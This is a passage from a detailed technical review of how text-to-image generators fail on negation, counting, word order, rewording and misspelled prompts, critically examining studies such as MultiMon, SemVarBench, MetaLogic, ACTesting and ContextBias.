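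For the second step, the researchers gave the 150 pairs to GPT-4 and asked for general types of failure that would matter in a picture. From pairs like the one about cups, GPT-4 produced a pattern called "quantifiers", meaning that the encoder may fail to distinguish "few", "some" and "many". Over three attempts on each collection, it named 14 patterns. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 found 11 and the older GPT-3.5 found eight. Without seeing any pairs, GPT-4 suggested only two of the 14, so its list did not come only from prior knowledge of such encoders' weaknesses.

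In the last step, GPT-4 wrote up to 82 new pairs from each description, such as "a bowl with many apples" and "a bowl with few apples" for quantifiers. Tong and colleagues counted a new pair as a success if its CLIP similarity was above 0.88. This step tests whether a pattern is a systematic failure, one that can be described in words and reproduced with new prompts. GPT-4 also used the patterns to write pairs about Pokémon Go, a game released after both collections were compiled, and 66.9 per cent of them passed the threshold.

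### The 14 patterns

The table gives the results for pairs that GPT-4 wrote from its own descriptions. Tong and colleagues publish many of their example pairs without labels, so some of the matches between examples and patterns are guesses.

| Pattern | Example or explanation | Pairs above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The same sentence with and without "not" | 100% |
| Quantifiers | "Many apples" and "few apples" | 98.7% |
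| Time | Opening a present and being about to open it | 96.2% |
| Swapped roles | "A lion hunting a gazelle" and "a gazelle hunting a lion" | 91.5% |
| Absence and presence | A landscape with and without a river | 91.5% |
| Spatial relations | A cat on top of a car and underneath it | 89.6% |
| Subtle differences | Small changes in meaning or connotation | 86.6% |
| Number | Juggling three balls and juggling five | 72.0% |
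| Near synonyms | Words with almost the same meaning | 65.9% |
| Intensity | Light rain and a heavy downpour | 62.5% |
| Identity of the subject | Man and woman, or adult and child | 62.2% |
| Actions and states | A waterfall flowing and a waterfall frozen | 41.5% |
| Attributes | Colour or size | 35.3% |
| Words with two meanings | The same word used in different senses | 1.2% |

Eleven of the 14 patterns pass the threshold at least half the time, although the paper's text says 12.

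The 0.88 threshold comes from a test in which people judged pictures. Tong and colleagues found that the share of failed pairs rose fairly steadily with CLIP similarity but jumped at 0.88, where about 65 per cent failed and only about one pair in three had correct pictures for both sentences. They warn that the threshold depends on the generator.

Some of the pairs that MultiMon counts as successes may not be failures by the generator. CLIP should give near synonyms nearly the same vector. A single still picture may suit both "a flower blooming in spring" and "a flower that will bloom in spring", or at least leave a judge unsure. Tong and colleagues note that a wind turbine "at rest" and one "in motion" might also look identical in a still picture. They used the turbine to test a video generator instead, and it showed the blades turning for "a wind turbine at rest".

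The rates also depend heavily on which language model writes the pairs. Given the same GPT-4 description of quantifiers, Claude produced pairs above the threshold 65.8 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 never did. For words with two meanings, Claude's rate was 51.1 per cent and GPT-4's was 1.2 per cent. This is probably because the models changed different amounts of each sentence. CLIP similarity tends to be high when two sentences share most of their words, so a model that adds only "not" will score well. Pairs like "a dog barking at the mailman" and "a dog sleeping on the porch" differ in more words and are easier to separate. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a generator gets each kind of prompt wrong.

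The low rate for words with two meanings is consistent with DALL-E 2 often drawing both senses of "bat" at once, because that failure involves one sentence and erroneous agreement requires two. MultiMon looks for small changes in meaning that barely change CLIP's vectors. It therefore misses cases where the vectors change a great deal, as when the added words in "a photo of a bat and a ball" make the animal disappear.

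### A blinded test on four generators

To test whether the suspect pairs produce wrong pictures, Tong and colleagues took 100 pairs from MultiMon and 100 from a baseline. The baseline followed the same procedure but began with random pairs of MS-COCO captions instead of pairs with high CLIP similarity. One baseline pair was "a woman painting a beautiful landscape" and "a beautiful landscape painting on a wall".

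For each pair, the researchers picked one of four generators at random: Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 or XL, or Midjourney 5.1. They used it to generate one picture for each sentence, which made 400 pictures in all. Two of the researchers then compared each picture with both sentences and decided whether it showed the first, the second or neither. These two did not know whether the pair came from MultiMon or the baseline. A pair counted as a failure if they matched at least one picture to the wrong sentence or to neither.

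The failure rate was 80.0 per cent for MultiMon and 20.5 per cent for the baseline. The baseline figure can include half a pair because the researchers pooled their two sets of labels. They considered about 9 per cent of the MultiMon pairs visually identical, meaning that both sentences described the same picture. If all of those counted as failures, removing them would leave a failure rate of about 78 per cent.

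A gap this wide between two groups of 100 cannot plausibly come from chance in the starting noise, but CLIP similarity is not the only other possible cause. Judges can match a picture to the right sentence more easily when the sentences describe different scenes, as with the woman painting and the painting on a wall. MultiMon's pairs often differ in one detail, so a small mistake is enough to make the picture fit the other sentence. Blinding the judges can't remove this difference, and they could probably guess where many pairs came from by reading them. A fairer baseline would use equally small edits that CLIP can distinguish.

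The failure rate also depends on whether pairs or pictures are counted. If a generator always ignores "few" and draws many cups, it gets one picture right and one wrong in every pair, so it would fail on 100 per cent of pairs but only 50 per cent of pictures. An 80 per cent failure rate for pairs could therefore mean that as few as 40 per cent of the pictures were wrong.

Each pair went to only one generator, so the test doesn't show whether a prompt that failed on Stable Diffusion would also fail on Midjourney. Tong and colleagues don't give separate failure rates for the four systems. With only about 25 MultiMon pairs for each one, those rates would be imprecise, since 20 failures in 25 would give a 95 per cent interval from 61 to 91 per cent. The result supports the claim that these prompts are hard for the group as a whole, but Midjourney could still do noticeably better or worse than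 the others.

Tong and colleagues obtained DALL-E's pictures through Microsoft's New Bing. These pictures appear only among the published examples and were not part of the count. According to the first version of the paper, the researchers ran both sentences of a pair and selected one incorrect output, so the examples show that DALL-E can fail on such prompts but not how often.

### DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3

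In the March 2024 revision, Tong and colleagues tested two generators with different text encoders. DeepFloyd uses T5, and DALL-E 3 uses an encoder that they describe as proprietary. They took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version, which predates DALL-E 3, and judged the new pictures by hand. DeepFloyd failed on 70.8 per cent and DALL-E 3 on 69.3 per cent.

Neither figure works out to a whole number of prompts out of 27, so the researchers presumably used several pictures or judgements per prompt, though they don't explain this. The sample is still small. If 19 of the 27 prompts failed, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 52 to 84 per cent.

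All 27 prompts were selected because they had already produced a wrong picture, video or 3D scene in another system. That suits a test of whether failures transfer between systems, but the rates can't be used to estimate how MultiMon's prompts perform in general. There is also no control group of similar prompts not selected for failing.

Many of the 27 are hard to draw or to judge whatever the encoder:

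- "a slightly tall building" gives the judge no height to check;
- "a plane flying below the sky" makes little sense as a description;
- "a runner is about to sprint" depends on what happens after the picture;
- "a birthday cake with 7 candles" requires an exact count.

Other prompts describe the less usual version of a scene, such as an empty glass, one shoe on the floor, a woman proposing to a man or a cat chasing a dog. A generator that defaults to the usual version will fail on these prompts even if its encoder registers every word. Testing the other prompt in each pair would have helped identify the cause. If a generator correctly draws a shelf with many books but also draws many books when the prompt says "few", the word "few" is the problem. If it fails on both prompts, it has a general problem drawing bookshelves.

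Tong and colleagues also don't say whether a language model revised the 27 prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, as one normally does, so the encoder may have received different text.

They also ran MultiMon again from the beginning with T5 in place of CLIP. GPT-4 named eight patterns for T5, and on average 77.3 per cent of the new pairs passed the similarity threshold. Negation, swapped roles and words with two meanings were among them, as they had been for CLIP. Tong and colleagues identify two patterns as unique to T5:

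- pronouns, where the encoder gives "he" and "they" similar vectors, although the number of people differs;
- time of day, where it gives similar vectors to sentences about sunrise and midnight.

The second has nearly the same name as a CLIP pattern, "temporal differences", but the CLIP pattern concerns past, present and future. Tong and colleagues show pictures in which DeepFloyd fails on prompts from these two patterns and Stable Diffusion XL succeeds. These are selected examples without a count, so they show little more than that such cases exist. The 77.3 per cent is also hard to compare with the figures for CLIP, because Tong and colleagues set the 0.88 threshold using CLIP similarity and do not describe recalibrating it for T5.

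### Do shared components explain shared failures?

Tong and colleagues argue that when many systems reuse one component, its errors spread to all of them. They connect this to algorithmic monoculture, the idea that systems built with similar methods or data will make similar mistakes. They also think the errors are hard to fix. If OpenAI fixed CLIP, most of the generators built on it would need retraining, because they were trained to use the old vectors.

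The argument was more persuasive in June 2023, when every generator in the study used CLIP or, in Midjourney's case, probably did. Even then, they did not all use the same encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP model, and version 2.1 uses OpenCLIP, which was trained with the same method.

If the failures came mainly from CLIP, generators with a different encoder should have avoided most of them, but DeepFloyd and DALL-E 3 still failed on about 70 per cent of the prompts. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign of wider gaps in the data used to train such encoders. Yet the discussion at the end of the revised paper keeps a sentence from the first version that attributes the failures to the fact that all the tested systems "(likely) rely on CLIP".

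Shared training data would explain the results about as well. Captions rarely mention what is absent from a picture, and photographs of cats chasing dogs are less common than photographs of dogs chasing cats. Any encoder or generator that learns from this data may have trouble with the same prompts. The task itself may also be a cause, since a still picture cannot easily show that someone is about to do something.

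The encoder probably matters for some failures. In the SAGE experiments, DeepFloyd had far lower failure rates than Stable Diffusion 2.1 in several categories. SAGE's prompts usually made a subject disappear from the image, whereas MultiMon's involve an absence, a number or an unusual arrangement. A different encoder may help to keep the subject in the picture but do less for negation and counting, though the two experiments' prompts and judges differed too much to be sure.

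Replacing the encoder inside a single generator is a more direct test. *NegT2IBench* (2026) reports such a replacement in Stable Diffusion 1.5, using NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to handle negation. Overall accuracy on its benchmark rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. Tong and colleagues predicted this kind of result if the encoder was repaired but the generator was not retrained. The result suggests that the encoder is not the only obstacle, but it doesn't rule out CLIP as a cause, because the picture-forming network had learned to work with the original vectors and might have made better use of the new ones after retraining.

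### Later tests of negation and number

Nobody appears to have published results from running MultiMon's prompts on generators newer than DALL-E 3, but several studies have tested the same patterns with new prompts. Negation, the pattern with the highest rate in MultiMon, remains difficult. Conwell and colleagues had earlier found the same difficulty with DALL-E 3.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (2026) reports a much larger experiment, with 916,272 pictures from six open and closed generators. The usual fault is that the unwanted thing still appears. The study pairs its negated prompts with positive ones, a control that the 27 prompts lacked. If a generator can't draw a river at all, leaving the river out of "a landscape without a river" doesn't show that it followed the instruction. *NegT2IBench* has a related limit because it checks whether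 the negated property is absent, not why. Both versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored far below the other models on that benchmark, so, at least by this measure, generators have improved since the ones Tong and colleagues tested in 2023.

*Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (2024) describes number errors in DALL-E 3 and in versions of Google's Imagen and Muse. When a prompt asked for different numbers of two or three kinds of object, DALL-E 3 often drew every kind but got the numbers wrong. Some smaller models frequently left out one kind. A MultiMon-style test would score both as a failure to register a number, although the second is subject omission. When asked for a single object, the Imagen models were especially likely to draw more than one if the object was a pistachio, an olive or a cookie. These foods usually appear in groups, so the errors fit the idea that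 generators default to familiar scenes.

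## Reordered and reworded prompts: SemVarBench and MetaLogic

MultiMon included pairs of prompts with swapped roles, such as "a lion hunting a gazelle" and "a gazelle hunting a lion". A generator that ignores word order fails on these pairs. A generator can also make the opposite mistake and change the picture when a prompt is reworded but its meaning stays the same. Du and colleagues published too few pictures to show how much word order matters.

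Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, introduced SemVarBench, a benchmark that tests for both faults at once.

### One sentence in three versions

Each test case in SemVarBench has three sentences:

- an anchor, such as "An old person kisses a young person";
- a version with a different meaning, "A young person kisses an old person";
- a version with the same meaning, "A young person is kissed by an old person".

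The last two sentences name the people in the same order but need different pictures, so a generator that relies only on noun order will get one of them wrong. For the same-meaning version, Zhu and colleagues allowed synonyms and slight rephrasing as well as reordering.

SemVarBench began with 171 caption pairs from Winoground, a test in which a program must match two pictures to two captions made of the same words. The pairs were turned into templates, and GPT-3.5 filled them with new content and swapped words according to fixed rules. The rules produce unusual scenes that a language model would rarely write on its own. Automatic checks removed more than 42 per cent of the first 48,000 cases, and 15 annotators and three experts reduced the rest to 11,454.

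Zhu and colleagues give the size of the test set as 648 in some places and 684 in others, with the size of the training set adjusted so that the total is always 11,454. They calculate the number of pictures as 684 × 3 sentences × 13 generators, or 26,676, which suggests that they used 684.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult sentences for the test set. They had generators such as DALL-E 3 illustrate the candidates, and favoured sentences whose pictures scored below 0.7 out of 1. The results therefore understate how well generators handle ordinary sentences, and may do so most for the generators used in the selection.

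### Calculating the effect score

A vision-language model gives each combination of sentence and picture up to 50 points for the objects and 50 for the relations between them. Dividing the total by 100 gives S(T, I), the match between sentence T and picture I. Let T_a be the anchor and I_a its picture, and let T_p and I_p be another version and its picture. The difference between the two pictures is

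γ = |S(T_a, I_p) − S(T_a, I_a)| + |S(T_p, I_p) − S(T_p, I_a)|

Zhu and colleagues calculate this once for the version with a different meaning and once for the version with the same meaning. The effect score is

κ = γ_changed − γ_kept

Suppose a generator draws all three kissing sentences perfectly. Each picture scores 1 with its own sentence and 0.5 with a sentence that reverses the roles, because the people are right but the relation is wrong. Then γ_changed is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, γ_kept is 0, and κ has its ideal value of 1.

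In a real example, DALL-E 3 drew a park with few benches and many trees, then a park with few trees and many benches, then the first park again with the two phrases in the opposite order. GPT-4 Turbo's scores give

γ_changed = |0.65 − 0.93| + |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.28

γ_kept = |0.93 − 0.93| + |0.95 − 0.94| = 0.01

κ = 0.28 − 0.01 = 0.27

The picture for "few trees and many benches" and the picture for the opposite request both scored 0.60 against that sentence, so the first fitted it no better than the second. The average match between the three pictures and their own sentences was 0.83, which alone would not have revealed the problem.

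Subtracting γ_kept also helps allow for chance differences in the starting noise. Suppose a generator always draws both people and a kiss, but picks the kisser at random. Two of its pictures will differ half the time whether or not the meaning changed, so both γ values average 0.5 and κ averages 0. A generator that draws the same scene every time also gets 0. If a generator gets the roles right with probability a for every sentence, κ averages (2a − 1)². On that simple model, a generator with a κ of 0.20 gets the roles right about 72 per cent of the time, so the score can look much worse than the result is.

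The score also depends on which sentence is the anchor. Suppose a generator draws "a dog chasing a cat" correctly 90 per cent of the time and "a cat chasing a dog" 30 per cent of the time, and reverses the chase in all other pictures. κ averages 0.16 if "a dog chasing a cat" is the anchor and −0.08 if "a cat chasing a dog" is. The second score is negative because two pictures generated from the harder sentence differ more often than a picture from one sentence and a picture from the other.

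Because the formula uses absolute values, a bad picture can raise the score. One anchor asked for hot coffee in a mug and cold tea in a glass, and the changed version swapped the drinks. The changed sentence scored only 0.25 with its own picture but 0.95 with the anchor's picture. This difference in the wrong direction contributed to a κ of 1.11, above the ideal value. Without the absolute values, the changed pair would have contributed −0.22 instead of 1.18. Zhu and colleagues show this case as an outlier and blame wrong scoring or poor pictures, but the formula would treat smaller errors of this kind the same way.

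### Scores for 13 generators

The table gives results for nine of the 13 generators, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last four are available only as services.

| Generator | Average match with own sentence | γ_changed | γ_kept | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| DeepFloyd | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
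| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Midjourney 6 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Ideogram 2 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

The other four (Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Cascade, PixArt-α and Kolors) scored between 0.00 and 0.03. For the older open models, changing the prompt's meaning altered the picture barely more than rewording the prompt did.

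The values of γ_kept include the effect of chance, so they don't by themselves show that harmless rewording disturbs the picture. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues would have had to generate two pictures from the anchor with different noise and calculate γ for that pair. The same-meaning sentences also differ more from the anchor than the sentences with a new meaning do. Their average edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into the other, is about 32, compared with 13. If pictures vary more when more of the text changes, this difference lowers κ for every generator.

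The choice of judge strongly affected the results. The highest κ was 0.20 with GPT-4o as judge and 0.10 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave smaller differences throughout. Three people scored 20 cases for each of the four commercial services. Their scores gave CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2 a κ of 0.19 each, close to GPT-4o's figures, but gave DALL-E 3 0.03 and Midjourney −0.12. On the cases drawn by CogView-3-Plus, the correlation with human scores was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhu and colleagues consider the automatic judges a reliable substitute for people, but the figures support that only for the broad ranking of generators, not for individual pictures.

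### Relations and attributes

SemVarBench divides its cases into relations between objects, comparisons (such as which of two things is taller) and attributes such as colour or material. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Ideogram 2 scored 0.07 on relations, 0.13 on comparisons and 0.19 on attributes. Colour was the easiest category with a substantial number of cases. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1, CogView-3-Plus and Ideogram 2 all scored between 0.33 and 0.37 on sentences such as one about a man in a purple shirt with a brown suitcase. (Zhu and colleagues say that many models exceed 0.4 on colour, but none does in their detailed results.)

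Scores for single categories are less certain, since each has at most 50 cases. On interactions such as kissing, Ideogram 2 scored 0.29 and CogView-3-Plus 0.07, although their overall scores are similar. Testing whether this gap is real would require more pictures per sentence.

Zhu and colleagues generated more pictures for one pair of prompts, 30 for each sentence. A picture counted as correct only if it showed both animals running in the same direction, with the chaser clearly behind the other.

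| Generator | "A dog chasing a cat" correct | "A cat chasing a dog" correct | Cat and dog reversed in the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 21 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| CogView-3-Plus | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

This is stronger evidence about word order than the main benchmark provides for any single sentence. Both prompts contain the same words, both animals appeared in every picture, and the gaps are too large to attribute to chance (Fisher's test gives p below 0.0001 for DALL-E 3 and about 0.005 for CogView-3-Plus). Reversed roles don't explain every failure, though, because the cat and dog did not interact at all in 17 of DALL-E 3's pictures for the second prompt.

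The result fits Conwell and Ullman's explanation for DALL-E 2, that generators do well on scenes that appear often in their training data. Zhu and colleagues tested that explanation by training Stable Diffusion XL further on 40 pictures of a cat chasing a mouse and 40 of a mouse chasing a cat. Designers had to edit or assemble the second set by hand.

After this training, correct pictures of a mouse chasing a cat rose from none to 10 of 30, and those of a cat chasing a mouse rose from 2 to 14. The improvement barely carried over to other subjects. For a bull and a man, correct pictures rose from 1 to 2 in one direction and from 2 to 3 in the other. A second experiment, with 80 pictures each of cats chasing dogs and dogs chasing cats, gave similarly poor results on new pairs.

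Zhu and colleagues conclude that generators fail to understand the relation itself, and that unbalanced data is not the main cause. The experiment shows that a few balanced examples don't teach a general idea of chasing. But it can't show what would have happened if the original training data had been balanced, because 80 or 160 pictures are unlikely to undo what the model learned from a far larger collection.

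Further training also exposed a conflict between the two things the benchmark measures. Zhu and colleagues used examples with high match scores to adjust the UNet of Stable Diffusion XL, which raised its κ for colour from 0.08 to 0.18. On height, one method of adjusting the text encoder raised γ_changed from 0.34 to 0.40 but also raised γ_kept from 0.23 to 0.53, so the model had become more sensitive to harmless rewording as well as to changes in meaning.

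Zhu and colleagues also compared text encoders. The encoders in PixArt-α and Kolors separated sentences with different meanings fairly well, but the pictures did not reflect the difference. FLUX.1's encoders separated the sentences less, yet its κ was higher. This is evidence that a good encoder is not enough. The comparison does not show why FLUX.1 did better, because its picture-forming network is also much larger, with 11.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) compared with PixArt-α's 0.6 billion.

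### MetaLogic: comparing two pictures with each other

In *MetaLogic*, Shen, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested only prompt changes that keep the meaning. Their method, metamorphic testing, comes from software engineering, where programmers use it to check programs whose correct output they don't know. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a program that gives different answers for the two has a fault, even if the tester cannot say which answer is wrong. Likewise, two logically equivalent prompts should yield pictures with the same objects.

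The prompts follow five laws of logic and use a cat, a dog, an apple, a banana and a cow. Below, ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The last column gives the mismatch rate for each law, averaged over FLUX.1 and DALL-E 3 and over all versions of the prompts.

| Law | In symbols | Example of an equivalent pair | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutative | P ∧ Q = Q ∧ P | "There is a cat and a dog"; "There is a dog and a cat" | 54% |
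| Associative | (P ∧ Q) ∧ R = P ∧ (Q ∧ R) | "There is both a cat and a dog, along with an apple"; "There is a cat, along with both a dog and an apple" | 73% |
| Distributive | P ∧ (Q ∨ R) = (P ∧ Q) ∨ (P ∧ R) | "There is a cat with either a dog or an apple"; "There is a cat with a dog or a cat with an apple" | 86% |
| Complement | ¬(¬P) = P | "It is not true that there is not a cat"; "There is a cat" | 52% |
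| De Morgan | ¬(P ∨ Q) = ¬P ∧ ¬Q | "There isn't a cat or a dog"; "There isn't a cat and there isn't a dog" | 59% |

Two correct pictures can differ for some of these examples, since "a cat or a dog" fits a picture of either animal. For the actual tests, Shen and colleagues replaced each alternative with a different ordering of the same objects, as in "a cat and a dog, or a dog and a cat". Other versions added positions, such as a cat on the right and a dog on the left.

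Florence-2, a vision model that lists the objects in a picture and draws a box around each, compared the two pictures in each pair. A pair matched if both pictures contained the same kinds of object in the same numbers. For prompts that specified positions, a program also compared the centres of the boxes from left to right or from top to bottom. Shen and colleagues don't say whether the comparison ignored objects that the prompt had not mentioned. If it didn't, an unmentioned table in only one picture would have counted as a mismatch.

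Because the method compares the pictures only with each other, two pictures can match even if both are wrong in the same way, for example if neither contains the dog. Shen and colleagues inspected samples of ten flagged pairs and judged about 90 per cent of the mismatches genuine. They report no similar check for pairs the detector passed.

FLUX.1 produced mismatched images for 59 per cent of pairs and DALL-E 3 for 71 per cent. The rate for FLUX.1 was 21 per cent on prompts that joined objects with "and" and gave no positions. Mismatches were more common when the prompt gave vertical positions (63 per cent) or horizontal ones (up to 85 per cent). In about 8 per cent of cases the generator wrote words into the picture, sometimes the whole prompt. This happened most often when the prompt was long and convoluted.

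### How many mismatches chance would produce

Suppose a generator gets 90 per cent of its pictures right regardless of the wording. Both pictures in a pair will be right 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Both will be wrong 1 per cent of the time, and some of those pairs may match by accident. The mismatch rate will therefore be 18 to 19 per cent, even though the wording had no effect. FLUX.1's mismatch rate on plain "and" prompts is only slightly higher, at 21 per cent.

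The higher mismatch rates could also occur without any sensitivity to wording. If two pictures match only when both are right, a mismatch rate of m corresponds to an accuracy of √(1 − m) for single pictures. FLUX.1 would produce 59 per cent mismatches if it got 64 per cent of pictures right, and DALL-E 3 would produce 71 per cent if it got 54 per cent right. These are plausible success rates for prompts with three objects in specified positions.

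Shen and colleagues could have tested this by giving each generator the same prompt twice and counting the mismatches. Only a higher mismatch rate for reworded pairs would be evidence that rewording does harm. They don't report such a test, and their description of the method doesn't suggest that they held seeds fixed. They suggest that some seeds may lead to more errors in objects and positions than others, which would produce mismatches under any wording. SemVarBench has a similar gap, but its effect score at least subtracts one kind of variation from another.

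The difference between the two generators probably has little to do with logic. Across both, 45.8 per cent of pairs for plain "and" prompts mismatched. If FLUX.1's share was 21 per cent, DALL-E 3's would be about 71 per cent, assuming equal numbers of pairs. On the other three kinds of prompt (those with "or", horizontal positions or vertical positions), the two generators would then both average between 71 and 72 per cent. Shen and colleagues observed that DALL-E 3 tended to draw several copies of an object when the prompt specified one. That alone would cause many mismatches on simple prompts, since the number of copies can vary from picture to picture.

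All four SemVarBench judges rated DALL-E 3 about as stable under rewording as FLUX.1, or more stable, so the benchmark does not show the same gap. A detector that counts every extra object can rank generators differently from a judge that scores the whole picture for relevance.

To stop DALL-E 3 from expanding the prompts, Shen and colleagues began each one with an instruction to use the text unchanged. They don't report checking whether this worked, so the two prompts in some pairs may have reached the image-generating network with different details added.

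### Prompts that are not equivalent

Several of MetaLogic's published templates pair prompts that allow or require different pictures, most clearly in the counting test. In the text, Shen and colleagues give a valid example, "two cats and a dog" and "a dog and two cats". But their list of templates pairs "a cat and two dogs" with "two cats and a dog", which describe different scenes. Only the first entry in the list, with one of each animal, pairs equivalent prompts.

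It isn't clear which version Shen and colleagues ran. They report a mismatch rate of about 10 per cent for one of each object, rising steeply beyond two. At seven or more, often fewer than 30 per cent of pairs matched. If the program had strictly compared pictures for the printed pairs, even a perfect generator would have failed every time from two onwards. The mismatch rate rose more gradually than that, which suggests that they used correct pairs or that the program compared only the total number of objects. Mismatches rose fastest for bananas, which they plausibly attribute to training photographs that show bananas in bunches.

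A less obvious problem is that one De Morgan template allows several correct pictures, although Shen and colleagues used double negatives so that each prompt would have only one. Without its repetition, the template reads "it is not the case that there is no cat and no dog". A picture with only a cat, only a dog or both fits that description, so two correct pictures can fail to match.

Ordinary language also differs from logic when a phrase is repeated. In logic, "P and P" means the same as "P", but "a cat and a cat" means two cats. One of the distributive templates describes either a cat, a dog and an apple, or "both" of two more lists of the same three things. A generator that draws two of each has arguably followed the second option. The distributive law had the highest mismatch rate, 86 per cent, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the added complexity may have distorted its results.

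The totals are also inconsistent. The researchers report 800 prompt pairs, two generators and 1,600 pictures, but one picture for each prompt from each generator would make 3,200. They don't explain whether each generator received half of the pairs or 1,600 is the number for one generator.

For prompts with "or", MetaLogic gives mismatch rates of 65.3, 75 and 62 per cent in different places. The first figure agrees best with the paper's other results. Averaging it with the rates for "and" (45.8 per cent), vertical positions (63 per cent) and horizontal positions (85 per cent) gives 64.8 per cent, the same as the average over the five laws, assuming the position figures cover both generators. The other two figures for "or" may be left over from earlier calculations or may cover a different set of prompts.

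MetaLogic therefore provides many examples of inconsistent pictures, but its mismatch rates do not measure how often a change of wording causes a failure.

### ACTesting and synonyms

Metamorphic testing of image generators began earlier, with *ACTesting* by Gu, Fang and colleagues (2023). They edited 4,062 captions from MS-COCO by replacing, removing or adding an object. Everything the edit didn't touch should have stayed in the picture. They generated 142,170 pictures from the edited captions, the unedited ones and several other comparison sets, using five systems that included DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion XL.

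Most of these edits change the meaning, but those in one comparison set replace words with synonyms at random. To score the pictures, a program tried to pick the right caption for each from 100 options.

| Generator | Unedited captions | Synonyms | One object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94.1% | 92.1% | 77.2% |
| DeepAI | 93.0% | 90.4% | 77.2% |
| Wan Xiang | 94.0% | 92.8% | 78.6% |
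| OpenJourney | 91.7% | 87.5% | 72.3% |
| DALL-E 2 | 93.9% | 92.3% | 84.8% |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score by 1 to 4 percentage points, and replacing an object lowered it by 9 to 19. The small drop for synonyms may partly be an error by the scoring program, which also has to recognise the new words.

The results look much worse under a stricter measure. When Gu and colleagues used detectors to check every object, they found errors in about 40 per cent of the tests with synonyms. They don't give the equivalent rate for unedited captions, but the detectors failed to find 18 to 24 per cent of the requested objects in pictures made from those captions. With two or three objects in a caption, that miss rate alone would produce errors in a large share of pictures. As in MetaLogic, most of the apparent failures could have occurred even if the wording had not changed.

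### Associations that survive rewording

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) measured whether features of the pictures stay equally common when the prompt changes, rather than comparing pictures in pairs. It tested FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image on prompts for people in 92 occupations. Some prompts named only the occupation, some added a suitable place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park. Each basic prompt had two wordings with the same meaning.

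The experiment used 1,656 prompts with ten seeds each and produced 66,240 pictures. GPT-5-mini recorded details such as clothing, tools, apparent gender and camera framing. In a separate check on 2,200 pictures per generator, where the prompt stated the detail outright, GPT-5-mini was right 90.2 per cent of the time on average.

Kolli and colleagues found that the typical features of an occupation were robust to rewording. They also persisted when the setting had nothing to do with the job. To measure how well a feature survives a change of setting, they used

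consistency = P / (1 + Δ)

where P is the percentage of pictures with the feature and Δ is the gap, in percentage points, between the settings where it is most and least common. For women among pictures of dancers, three of the four generators scored 100, which means that every dancer was a woman in every setting. FLUX.1 scored only 19.7, but this does not have to mean that it drew many men. A generator that drew women in 98.5 per cent of pictures, with a gap of four points between settings, would get the same score.

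These results are evidence that some changes of wording leave the picture largely the same. Each comparison uses many seeds, so one unusual picture has little influence. But the prompts are easier in one important way, because they centre on one person whose usual appearance the generator has learned well. They don't test whether the generator leaves out a second object or mixes up who is chasing whom.

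This kind of stability can also be a fault. If a generator puts a doctor in a white coat however the prompt is worded, it is consistent, but a user who asks for a doctor exercising in a park may not want the coat. Kolli and colleagues found that scene composition and framing responded most to the setting, while the person's clothes and tools often stayed the same.

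## Typing errors, look-alike letters and unfamiliar words

The prompts in SemVarBench and MetaLogic use correctly spelled English words. People also mistype prompts, paste in letters from other alphabets and use words that were rare in a generator's training data. A human reader can often tell what such a prompt means, and when they can, the picture should not change.

### What a wrong letter does to the tokens

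CLIP's tokenizer does not correct spelling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which "A red ball on green grass under a blue sky" becomes "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky". A common word like "sky" is a single token, but the tokenizer splits "skky" into fragments, for instance "sk" and "ky", and neither has the vector for "sky". The text encoder may still recover the meaning from the fragments and the words before them, particularly if the same mistake was common in CLIP's training captions.

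The position of the error also matters because CLIP's encoder passes information only forwards. A typo at the end of the sentence, such as "skky", doesn't change the vectors for "red ball", but one near the beginning, such as "rde", can change every vector after it.

Some errors don't change the tokens. Gao and colleagues include changes of case among their typing errors, and one of their examples turns "sky" into "SKY", a difference that CLIP's tokenizer ignores. The same example also turns "red" into "read", a real word with its own vector. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2024 survey, questions whether the picture should stay the same when an edit changes a keyword.

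### Searching for harmful misspellings

Gao and colleagues wanted to test Stable Diffusion with errors that people might really make, but used a program to choose them. The program leaves out each word of a prompt in turn and generates pictures, to find the word that affects them most. It then makes five random misspellings of that word, generates a set of pictures for each, and keeps the misspelling that changes the pictures most. If the change is still too small, it moves on to the next word.

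To measure the change, the program can use CLIP to score how well each picture matches the original prompt, and compare the scores for the old and new pictures:

t = (average old score − average new score) / standard error of the difference

Using a set of pictures, typically 15, makes it less likely that the search will pick a misspelling because of one unlucky seed.

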